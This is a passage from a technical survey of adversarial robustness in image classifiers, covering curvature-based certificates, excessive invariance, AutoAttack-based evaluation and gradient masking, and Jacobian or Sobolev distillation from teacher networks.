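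At a larger L2 radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi certified 69.79% with two-layer networks, 57.78% with three layers and 53.19% with four, compared with about 45% for the best competing method in each case. By default, they computed certificates only against the class with the second-highest score. A complete certificate needs the smallest radius over all nine wrong classes, so these figures may be somewhat too high. They left CIFAR-10 out of this comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

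Later work improves the bounds and uses them in training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates a provable curvature bound for smooth networks from the bounds of their parts. Adding this bound to the training objective raised certified accuracy and often clean accuracy. The paper leaves tighter bounds for deeper networks to future work.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a robustness bound based on normalised curvature, but it is far too loose to explain their results. Their network with the lowest curvature had an average normalised curvature of 25 and an average gradient norm of about 9.9. Even if 25 were the maximum curvature, their theorem would allow a perturbation of length 0.1 to raise the loss by up to 31, whereas guessing uniformly among the 100 classes gives a loss of only 4.6. They measured 63.4% robustness at that distance by attacking the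 network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

An alternative is to build the Lipschitz limit into the network. Spectral normalisation does this layer by layer, and other methods make the weight matrices orthogonal, which preserves the length of every vector. If no layer can stretch a vector, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a margin of 2 certifies an L2 radius of 2/√2, or about 1.41, with no further calculation. Orthogonal layers also remove one source of looseness in the bound, since they stretch no direction more than another. However, such limits can make training harder. When Srinivas and colleagues fixed the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation at 1, their networks tended to diverge or fail to train, so they used an adjustable cap instead.

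Hein and Andriushchenko object to any global Lipschitz limit because, they argue, an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply in between, so its global Lipschitz constant reflects only the sharp transitions. But a robust classifier doesn't need that shape. A two-class score could instead be the signed distance to the correct decision boundary. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is exactly the largest radius that anyone could certify. The practical difficulty is training a network to approximate it.

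### Insensitive and wrong

A constant classifier has zero derivatives everywhere and an infinite safe radius, but it is useless. Certified accuracy partly allows for this by counting only inputs that the network classifies correctly. It still assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the certified neighbourhood. If a perturbation within that neighbourhood turns a 3 into a 5, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a 3.

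In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much of an image a classifier can ignore. They built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run exactly in reverse. The first numbers in the list are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, the result kept the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

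The network was competitive for its time, with a top-1 error of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152, where the logits matched approximately. Some invariance is unavoidable because an image has far more pixels than there are classes, but surprisingly, images with the same logits include natural-looking pictures of completely different things.

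In a simpler test, the classes were two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence. Their proposed loss trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to prevent this. They prove that it helps under assumptions about how the altered images differ from the training data.

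These experiments used ordinary training and allowed changes of any size, so they don't show that robust training makes the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that it does, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST with limited perturbations in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test digits, their automated attack found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, then changed the original towards that image within the limit. They also made some examples by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label.

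| L-infinity limit (pixels from 0 to 1) | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4 agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated examples and only 12% of the handmade ones. A network that never changed its answer would score almost the same, because people kept the original label for 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for many of these images.

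The problem isn't confined to networks certified at limits as large as 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks robust only to perturbations below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their examples than undefended networks were. They accept that a certificate can't force this kind of mistake if every perturbation within its limit preserves the correct label. Perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, don't normally change what a person sees.

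Choosing a smaller limit doesn't fully solve the problem either, because pixel distances match human judgement poorly. In one ImageNet example, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird recognisable. A limit large enough to include the noisy bird also requires the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch, and a smaller limit allows it to misclassify the noisy bird. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as the classification task, because with such a distance one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

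Hein and Andriushchenko saw the same kind of image as a sign of success. For some of their regularised classifiers, changing the prediction took a perturbation so large that the image looked like another class, and they took this to mean that the classifier had found the correct boundary. That is reasonable if the prediction changes at about the same point as a person's judgement, but the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested often kept their original prediction after a person's judgement would have changed.

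Tramèr and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which adds altered training images with correct labels, as a possible remedy for both kinds of error. A network can learn from these images which changes matter, whereas a penalty on the full Jacobian discourages it from responding to any change. They ran their human-labelled tests only on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had achieved strong robustness. They expect the same conflict on harder datasets once networks trained on those datasets become robust to larger perturbations.

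## Testing whether a smoother network is more robust

Few deep networks have a certificate at a useful radius, so most claims of robustness rest on attacks. An attack that changes the label proves that an error exists, but one that fails may have just searched badly, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Evaluators need to be especially careful with derivative penalties, which alter the gradients that most attacks follow. The checks below are in the order an evaluator would run them.

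### Before the attacks

The evaluator first fixes the type of perturbation and its limit, such as L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. An unusual limit is a warning sign because it makes the result hard to compare with others, and a small limit doesn't rule out gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested two CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255. The networks' developers had reported robust accuracies of 34.0% and 30.4%, but the re-test found 1.02% and 0.00% because the original attacks had missed adversarial examples within that limit.

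The next step is to measure the norms of the loss gradient and the logit Jacobian on held-out images. A loss gradient that almost vanishes while the Jacobian does not is a warning sign. This happens when the softmax saturates, and limited numerical precision makes it worse. In single precision, if the correct class's logit exceeds the others by 110, the wrong classes' probabilities become exactly zero, so the loss gradient is also zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every logit by 10 restores a usable gradient without changing any predicted label.

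Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss only lowered its accuracy to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made such an attack far more effective, but the network still classified 40.22% of images correctly under all their attacks. A network whose vanishing loss gradients hide errors can therefore still be partly robust.

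### Weak, strong and gradient-free attacks

The evaluator then compares a single gradient step with longer attacks, random restarts and different attack losses. If the search works, extra effort should find more errors until the results level off. It is a warning sign if a single-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step one, or if accuracy keeps falling with every increase in effort. A sharply curved loss surface can produce both results, because the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away.

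Even a moderate fall in accuracy under a stronger attack can change which method looks best. Qin and colleagues attacked their softplus networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under a weaker, 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network had 56.76% accuracy and the one trained with the local linearity regulariser (LLR) had 54.24%. Under the strongest attack, LLR led by 2.3 points. They suggest that adversarial training may also cause some masking.

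Close agreement between weak and strong attacks doesn't rule out gradient masking. A nearly linear loss produces such agreement, but so does a loss gradient of zero, because every attack that follows the gradient then fails equally. The evaluator therefore also needs a gradient-free attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Such attacks usually search less efficiently, so finding many errors that the gradient attacks missed is a warning sign of masking.

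Making this comparison image by image helps because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this on 1,000 images for CURE, their curvature penalty. PGD and the gradient-free attack SPSA reached similar gaps between the true and adversarial scores on all but a few images.

### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that an evaluator has no settings to tune. It consists of four attacks:

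- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy tests whether following the loss gradient leads to an error. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses the same search but tests whether the scale of the scores was hiding errors. It runs separately towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using the gradients of the logits.
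- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

For a correctly classified image, the basic DLR loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in descending order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. The cross-entropy gradient would be exactly zero for the larger scores, but the DLR gradient remains usable. The version that targets a chosen class is also unaffected by rescaling.

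AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The attacks need to differ because each can fail badly on its own. Croce and Hein compared the accuracy left by each attack with that left by the most successful one on the same network. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for Auto-PGD on the DLR loss. The attacks can also succeed on different images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy and the four together left 29.35%.

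Large disagreements between the components are a warning sign, and so is a combined result far below the developers' own result. Small differences are common and don't necessarily mean that a defence has failed. On MNIST, for example, Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 88.56%, two points lower than either version of Auto-PGD did.

### Larger limits and clean accuracy

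Raising the perturbation limit can show whether an attack is working, because the correct result is known at large limits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 1 lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the network gives every image the same label. A limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the network can be right on at most one class, which is 10% of images in CIFAR-10's balanced test set. If measured robust accuracy is above 10% at this limit, the attack has missed errors. Accuracy that rises with the limit is also a sign of a failing attack, because the larger limit includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed.

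The function from the previous section that is flat at every data point would fail this test. A gradient attack that starts at a training input never moves, so measured accuracy stays at 100% at every perturbation limit.

The last step is to report the network's clean and robust accuracy, along with the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. Masking can hide errors without moving the decision boundary much, so a masked network may keep nearly all its clean accuracy. Of the networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, six had clean accuracy above 90%, and all six had robust accuracy at least 15 points lower than reported.

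High clean accuracy is less suspicious now because the best networks train on far more images, but real robustness still tends to reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. CURE reduced it by more in its developers' own tests, by 13.7 points for the ResNet-18 and 11.5 for the WideResNet.

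### The re-tests of CURE and LLR

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks, including two trained with CURE and one with LLR. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with adversarially trained networks for comparison:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
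| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Single-step adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |

Seven other networks in the same test lost between 23 and 40 points. The largest fall in the study was 64 points, for a network on MNIST.

CURE's drops of 2.9 and 2.6 points are similar to those of adversarial training, and they don't appear to come from gradient masking. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left the WideResNet with 41.72% accuracy, almost exactly the reported figure. Switching to the DLR loss lowered this to 40.29%, and targeting each wrong class lowered it to 38.50%. The original attack had useful gradients to follow, but its objective was less effective.

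AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy of every method except LLR. LLR's figure held up partly because Qin and colleagues had already tested it thoroughly, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. A small drop in a re-test shows that the original evaluation was good, but robustness has to be judged from the final accuracy. LLR's final accuracy ranked fifth among the 25 networks tested at 8/255, and three of the four above it used extra data or pre-training.

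The re-tests therefore support the claim that penalising curvature gives real robustness, but not the stronger claim that CURE matches adversarial training. The ResNet-18 trained with single-step attacks had 9.5 points higher robust accuracy than the one trained with CURE, and its clean accuracy was also higher.

LLR plausibly protects against masking, because it penalises the curvature in the loss that misdirects gradient attacks. Other derivative regularisers may lack this protection. In the same tests, the accuracy of a network trained so that its Jacobian resembled natural images fell from 15.5% to 0.26%.

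### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks using AutoAttack and any stronger results that researchers submit. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. This network is a very large WideResNet whose training included 300 million synthetic images. The top three entries all build on adversarial training, and none relies on a Jacobian or curvature penalty.

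LLR's 52.84% is 21 points behind the leader, but the networks differ so much in size and training data that the gap is weak evidence about the penalty itself. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gradient-penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has 51.58% robust accuracy, which would put it above the 46.69% average that Bunzel gives for 30 RobustBench networks. Derivative penalties can therefore be competitive, even though they don't lead on CIFAR-10.

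The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry shows how small derivatives can make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. Its method, MeanSparse, takes the leading network and adds an operation that replaces a feature with its average value whenever the two are close. Small changes in that feature then have no effect on the network's output, so no gradient passes through. AutoAttack measured 75.28% robust accuracy, an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the original network. An adapted attack, which substitutes a usable gradient for the blocked one, lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original.

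The whole gain also disappeared on CIFAR-100 once the attack was adapted to the flat regions. RobustBench lists MeanSparse's robust accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the network that MeanSparse modifies.

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness in less obvious ways. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack found the most new errors per step. These combinations gave a lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading RobustBench defences. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews another problem, imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the attack's loss dominates and misdirects the search. An attack designed for this problem was more effective than AutoAttack on 16 of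 20 defended networks.

Defences that make random choices need different tests, because a perturbation may work on one run and fail on the next. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step for such defences. They argue that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence, and the MeanSparse results are a good reason to add an attack designed for the method under test.

### Noise, corruptions and shifted data

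An attack uses the worst perturbation within its limit, whereas ordinary noise is random. To first order, random noise with standard deviation s in every pixel gives the change in the margin a standard deviation of s times the L2 norm of the margin's gradient, while an L-infinity attack of size s lowers the margin by s times the L1 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the L1 norm is about 44 times the L2 norm if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed around zero. A network can therefore be reliable under visible noise and still fail under an attack many times smaller, as Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST.

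Halving the gradient without changing the margin halves the effects of both random noise and attacks, so a derivative penalty should help against both. Hoffman and colleagues report that their Jacobian penalty did improve robustness to both.

Robustness to changes such as brighter lighting is harder to predict, because these changes move many pixels together in a fixed pattern. Suppose a penalty changes the margin's gradient at a two-pixel image from (3, −3) to (2, 2). The L1 norm falls from 6 to 4 and the L2 norm from 4.24 to 2.83, so the network is less sensitive by both measures. But it is now more sensitive to brightness, because brightening both pixels by b changes the margin by 4b, whereas before it left the margin unchanged.

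Common corruptions can also be far larger than the perturbations used in training. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 changes the image by an L2 distance of 5.5, while a perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel has an L2 length of at most 1.7. Derivatives at the original image may not be useful for predicting the network's behaviour that far away.

There is little evidence that smoother networks do better on shifted data. The digit tests by Hoffman and colleagues and the robot tests by Zhang and colleagues showed at most small benefits. Robustness to one kind of attack also doesn't reliably carry over to others. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 networks and nine attack types in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A claim of robustness to noise, corruptions or new data therefore needs a test on that kind of change.

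### Reading a table of results

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show how to recognise masking. The ResNet-110 was trained with an alternative to the softmax cross-entropy loss. The DenseNet-121 keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The perturbation limit was 0.031 for the DenseNet and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the others.

| | ResNet-110 | DenseNet-121 | CURE, WideResNet | LLR, WideResNet |
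|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 79.28% | 83.11% | 86.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% | 41.72% | 55.70% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% | 38.50% | 52.85% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% | 38.97% | 53.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% | 47.69% | 60.01% |
| All four | 0.00% | 18.50% | 38.50% | 52.84% |

The DLR attack reduces the ResNet-110's accuracy to zero, although the network appears extremely robust when tested only with the cross-entropy attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also finds far more errors than the cross-entropy attack. The DLR attack succeeds using gradients of the same scores, so those gradients are informative and the problem is in the cross-entropy.

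Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem for the DenseNet-121. Its scores jump as units switch on and off, so their gradients poorly predict the scores of nearby inputs. FAB fails on every image, while Square Attack finds more errors than any gradient attack. Even an accuracy of 18.50% overstates the network's robustness, because accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts.

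The CURE and LLR columns show the opposite pattern. Square Attack is the weakest of the four, as expected when gradients are informative. The accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within about three points of each other, and combining all four attacks lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 points more than the best single attack.

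## Training one network to copy another's derivatives

Derivative penalties push a network's sensitivity towards zero. Another approach trains a new network to match the derivatives of an already trained one. This extends distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs as well as, or instead of, the labels. Distillation is usually used to replace a large network or an ensemble with a smaller network that needs less computation.

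The standard distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's probabilities, computed after dividing both sets of logits by a temperature. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Each image provides one target number per class. The teacher's Jacobian adds one target for every pair of a class and an input coordinate, or 307,200 targets for a 32×32 colour image and 100 classes.

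### Sobolev training

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add derivatives to the training target. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. With squared errors and first derivatives only, the student S minimises the sum over the training inputs of

‖S(x) − T(x)‖² + ‖J_S(x) − J_T(x)‖²

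where T is the teacher and J_S and J_T are the two Jacobians. The objective can include higher derivatives, but the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere.

Derivatives can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Finding a linear function of d inputs from its values takes at least d + 1 points, but one point is enough if the gradient is also known. Deep ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a similar reduction is plausible, though Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the pieces aren't independent and their boundaries move during training.

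Comparing full Jacobians takes one backward pass per output for each network. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this with random projections, much as Hoffman and colleagues later did for the Jacobian penalty. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry per output and compare vᵀJ_S with vᵀJ_T, which takes one backward pass per network. With K outputs, the squared difference averages ‖J_S − J_T‖²/K. Training still requires double backpropagation, because it differentiates the student's projected gradient with respect to the student's weights.

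They first tested the method on seven standard functions of two variables, using 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. Matching derivatives reduced the test error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude, and helped most when data was scarce. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small ripples. A simpler function, x + 0.1·sin(50x), shows the problem. Its values stay within 0.1 of x, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. With only a few points, a network that matches those slopes learns about individual ripples and may miss the overall trend. With enough points, Sobolev training reduced the error on Ackley's function too.

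The distillation experiment used agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each teacher network took recent screen images and output a probability for every action. Czarnecki and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of the teacher's play and trained a smaller network to match its probabilities and random projections of the gradients of their logarithms. On held-out episodes, the student trained with derivatives agreed with the teacher more closely than one trained without them, and the benefit was again largest when training data was scarce. The gain was small on Pong, where the teacher's actions rarely matter. These tests measured agreement on frames from the teacher's play, which is easier for the student than playing the game itself.

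Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can approximate any continuously differentiable function on a bounded, closed region together with its first derivatives. They prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, trained in infinitely small steps from random weights, fits any given values and directional derivatives at a finite set of well-separated inputs. Because the targets can be anything, a perfect fit at those inputs is weak evidence about what the network does between them.

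### Why input noise has almost the same effect

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a student network can learn its teacher's derivatives just by matching the teacher's outputs on slightly noisy inputs, without computing the derivatives.

Let d be the difference between the two networks' outputs at x, and D the difference between their Jacobians. Add the same noise η to the input of both networks, with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate, independent across coordinates. To first order, the difference between their outputs becomes d + Dη, and its squared length is

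‖d‖² + 2d·Dη + ‖Dη‖²

The middle term averages zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last averages s²‖D‖², as in the earlier argument about noise and derivative penalties. Therefore

average of ‖T(x + η) − S(x + η)‖² ≈ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖² + s²‖J_T(x) − J_S(x)‖²

Training a network on noisy inputs with their original labels pushes its Jacobian towards zero. When a teacher instead produces a new target for each noisy input, the student's Jacobian moves towards the teacher's.

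Srinivas and Fleuret give the error of this formula as order s⁴, but for smooth networks the formula also omits a term of order s². For each output, this term multiplies the difference between the two networks' values by the trace of the difference between their Hessians. The term is zero when the outputs already agree, and also for piecewise linear networks if the noise is small enough to stay within one linear piece.

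Matching outputs on noisy images avoids double backpropagation, but each noisy copy of an image measures the difference between the Jacobians in only one direction. For an image with 3,072 inputs, determining the whole difference takes at least 3,072 independent perturbations. But larger noise can reveal errors that derivatives miss. Jacobian matching at x finds no error in the first section's student, the small two-class model without its ReLU. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs is 0.63, because the noise switches the teacher's ReLU on about 16% of the time.

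The right way to compare Jacobians depends on how the outputs are compared. Srinivas and Fleuret also give a formula for cross-entropy, but they found the cross-entropy versions unstable and used squared error. A flaw in their printed formula may partly explain the instability. The student's gradients appear only in a term that decreases without limit as those gradients grow in the teacher's direction. The full second-order expansion also has a term in the square of the student's gradients, which prevents this.

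### The effect of the amount of data

To save computation, Srinivas and Fleuret matched the gradient of just one output, the one for the correct class. Without labels, one can use the largest output instead. Their teacher was a nine-layer network trained on all of CIFAR-100, with 64.78% accuracy, and their student had four layers. These are the student's test accuracies for different numbers of training images per class:

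| Student learns from | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.69% | 13.9% | 20.03% | 37.6% | 44.92% | 54.28% |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13% | 26.97% | 33.92% | 46.47% | 50.92% | 56.65% |
| Labels and gradients | 6.78% | 23.94% | 32.03% | 45.71% | 51.47% | 53.44% |
| Labels, outputs and gradients | 13.78% | 33.39% | 39.55% | 49.49% | 52.43% | 54.57% |

Training the student to match the teacher's gradients, as well as the labels and the teacher's outputs, raised accuracy by 6.4 points with five images per class and by 1.5 points with 100, but lowered it by 2.1 points with the full dataset. A small student may be unable to match everything about its teacher, so that with enough images, fitting the gradients makes it fit the outputs less well. With 100 images per class, the student came within two points of the accuracy that labels alone achieved with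 five times as much data. Most of the gain over labels alone came from the teacher's outputs, and the teacher had learned from the full dataset.

Gradient matching was harder when the teacher had learned a different task. Srinivas and Fleuret used a 34-layer teacher trained on ImageNet to help a nine-layer student classify indoor scenes, but training couldn't reduce the Jacobian loss at all. They switched to the gradients of intermediate feature maps and matched only their directions. With ten images per class, this new loss fell by 26% at the shallowest layer they tried and by 1% at the deepest. Adding this loss to a method that already matched outputs and feature maps changed accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

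### Copying a robust teacher's gradients

If a robust network's gradients reflect whatever makes it robust, a student might become robust by copying them, without any adversarial training of its own. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, tried this with teachers that came from other tasks. They took an adversarially trained network, replaced its last layer and trained only that layer on unaltered images from the new task. The student then learned from unaltered images with a loss of three parts:

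- the cross-entropy on the labels
- the squared distance between the student's loss gradient and the teacher's
- a term from a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell the two networks' gradients apart while the student learns to make them indistinguishable

These are their results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
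|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | not reported |
| Student, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The second student in the table has the most convincing result. It came within 2.3 points of adversarial training under the longest attack, and its accuracy had nearly levelled off. The student with the learned filter lost 40 points between 5 and 100 steps, so its apparent robustness under short attacks was mostly false. The student with the MNIST teacher was still losing accuracy quickly at 20 steps, so its 43.5% is an unreliable estimate.

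All these figures come from PGD, and the paper predates AutoAttack. A stronger test would be useful because the robustness of a closely related method, by the same three researchers and a colleague, collapsed in Croce and Hein's tests. That method produced the network with a Jacobian resembling natural images.

It is also unclear how much the students copied. The MNIST teacher had 33.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD, both far below its student's. Chan and colleagues argue that matching gradients transfers an upper bound on robustness from teacher to student, but an upper bound doesn't guarantee any robustness. In their CIFAR-100 tests, the discriminator mattered much more than the squared distance. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 21.7% with both terms, 16.0% with only the discriminator and 3.9% with only the distance.

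### Matching output differences instead

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, start from methods that already combine adversarial training with a robust teacher's outputs. These methods compute an adversarial perturbation δ for each image, which Lee and colleagues reuse to compare

S(x + δ) − S(x − δ) with T(x + δ) − T(x − δ)

If both networks are nearly linear over this distance, the two differences are about 2J_Sδ and 2J_Tδ, so making them equal matches the Jacobians along δ, which changes during training. The method needs no double backpropagation. Near-linearity is a reasonable assumption for adversarially trained networks. In three robust teachers, the error of the linear approximation was 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's size for random perturbations of up to 8/255.

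These are their results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-28-10 teacher. The teacher has 72.58% clean accuracy and 38.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column is the average cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's input gradients on test images. ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD are existing distillation methods that differ mainly in how they use the teacher during the attack.

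| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 61.51% | 24.77% | 0.439 |
| ARD with indirect matching | 61.62% | 28.79% | 0.571 |
| RSLAD | 60.22% | 26.76% | 0.492 |
| RSLAD with indirect matching | 62.06% | 29.78% | 0.582 |
| AdaAD | 64.43% | 28.06% | 0.567 |
| AdaAD with indirect matching | 64.44% | 30.32% | 0.643 |

This is stronger evidence than PGD results alone because the developers used AutoAttack themselves. The gain can vary considerably with the attack. For example, when they added indirect matching to TRADES for a smaller student, MobileNetV2, accuracy rose by 4.6 points under PGD and 1.4 under AutoAttack. Gains were also smaller on CIFAR-10, where AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 52.79% to 54.02%.

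To test whether the new term helped only by making the student's outputs change less, as an ordinary penalty would, Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher's output difference with zero. When this version was added to ARD, accuracy under AutoAttack reached only about 26%, and clean accuracy fell to between 50% and 58%, depending on the weight. The teacher's differences therefore contributed something beyond smoothing.

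Matching the gradients directly worked much less well. Lee and colleagues tried 13 weights between 1 and 10,000, and AutoAttack accuracy never exceeded 25.33%. At a weight of 3,000, the distance between the student's and teacher's gradients was 0.104, almost as small as the 0.101 from indirect matching. But the cosine between the two gradients stayed at 0.441, and clean accuracy fell to 51.30%. The student had probably reduced the distance by shrinking its gradients rather than turning them towards the teacher's.

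Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, and suggest that comparing gradients entry by entry is too much like comparing raw pixels. The student's ReLUs may also be a cause. As with gradient penalties, double backpropagation misses the jump in a derivative when a ReLU switches on or off, whereas the difference between outputs at two points includes the effect of any jump between them.

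Researchers have also matched input gradients between language models. Lee and colleagues cite *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022) as an example that computes the gradients directly. Because words are discrete, researchers normally differentiate a language model with respect to the vectors that represent the words.

### Choosing what to match

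The full Jacobian contains the most information, and random projections make matching it practical. Matching only the correct class's row takes about as much computation as using random projections, but doesn't constrain the other rows. In the small model, a student could match the row (2, 1) for class 1 exactly and have any row for class 2, so the gradient of its margin could point anywhere. Matching only the gradients' directions is useful when the teacher's scores are on a different scale, but it doesn't penalise a student whose gradients are ten times too long.

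Loss gradients nearly vanish when a network is confident, so matching them there by squared distance teaches the student almost nothing about the teacher's logits. Matching the gradients of the logits can penalise differences that don't matter, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change these gradients without changing any probability. Matching the gradients of the log-probabilities, as Czarnecki and colleagues did for the Atari agents, avoids both problems.

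A student meant to copy its teacher faithfully should also be trained to match the teacher's outputs. Czarnecki and colleagues show that if the training loss combines the labels with the teacher's loss gradients, as in Chan and colleagues' method, an exact copy of the teacher may not minimise that loss. A different student could reduce the label error by more than it increases the gradient mismatch.

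The noise argument gives a starting weight of s² for the Jacobian term, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and the squared output error has a weight of 1. For pixels between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 8/255, this weight is about 0.001. Much larger weights correspond to noise so large that the linear approximation may no longer hold.

Training a network to match outputs can help even when only its derivatives will be used. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks to predict the loss gradient at hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so that earlier layers could update without waiting for a full backward pass. The classifier reached 88.5% accuracy when the small networks learned from gradients alone, 93.2% with loss values alone and 93.5% with both.

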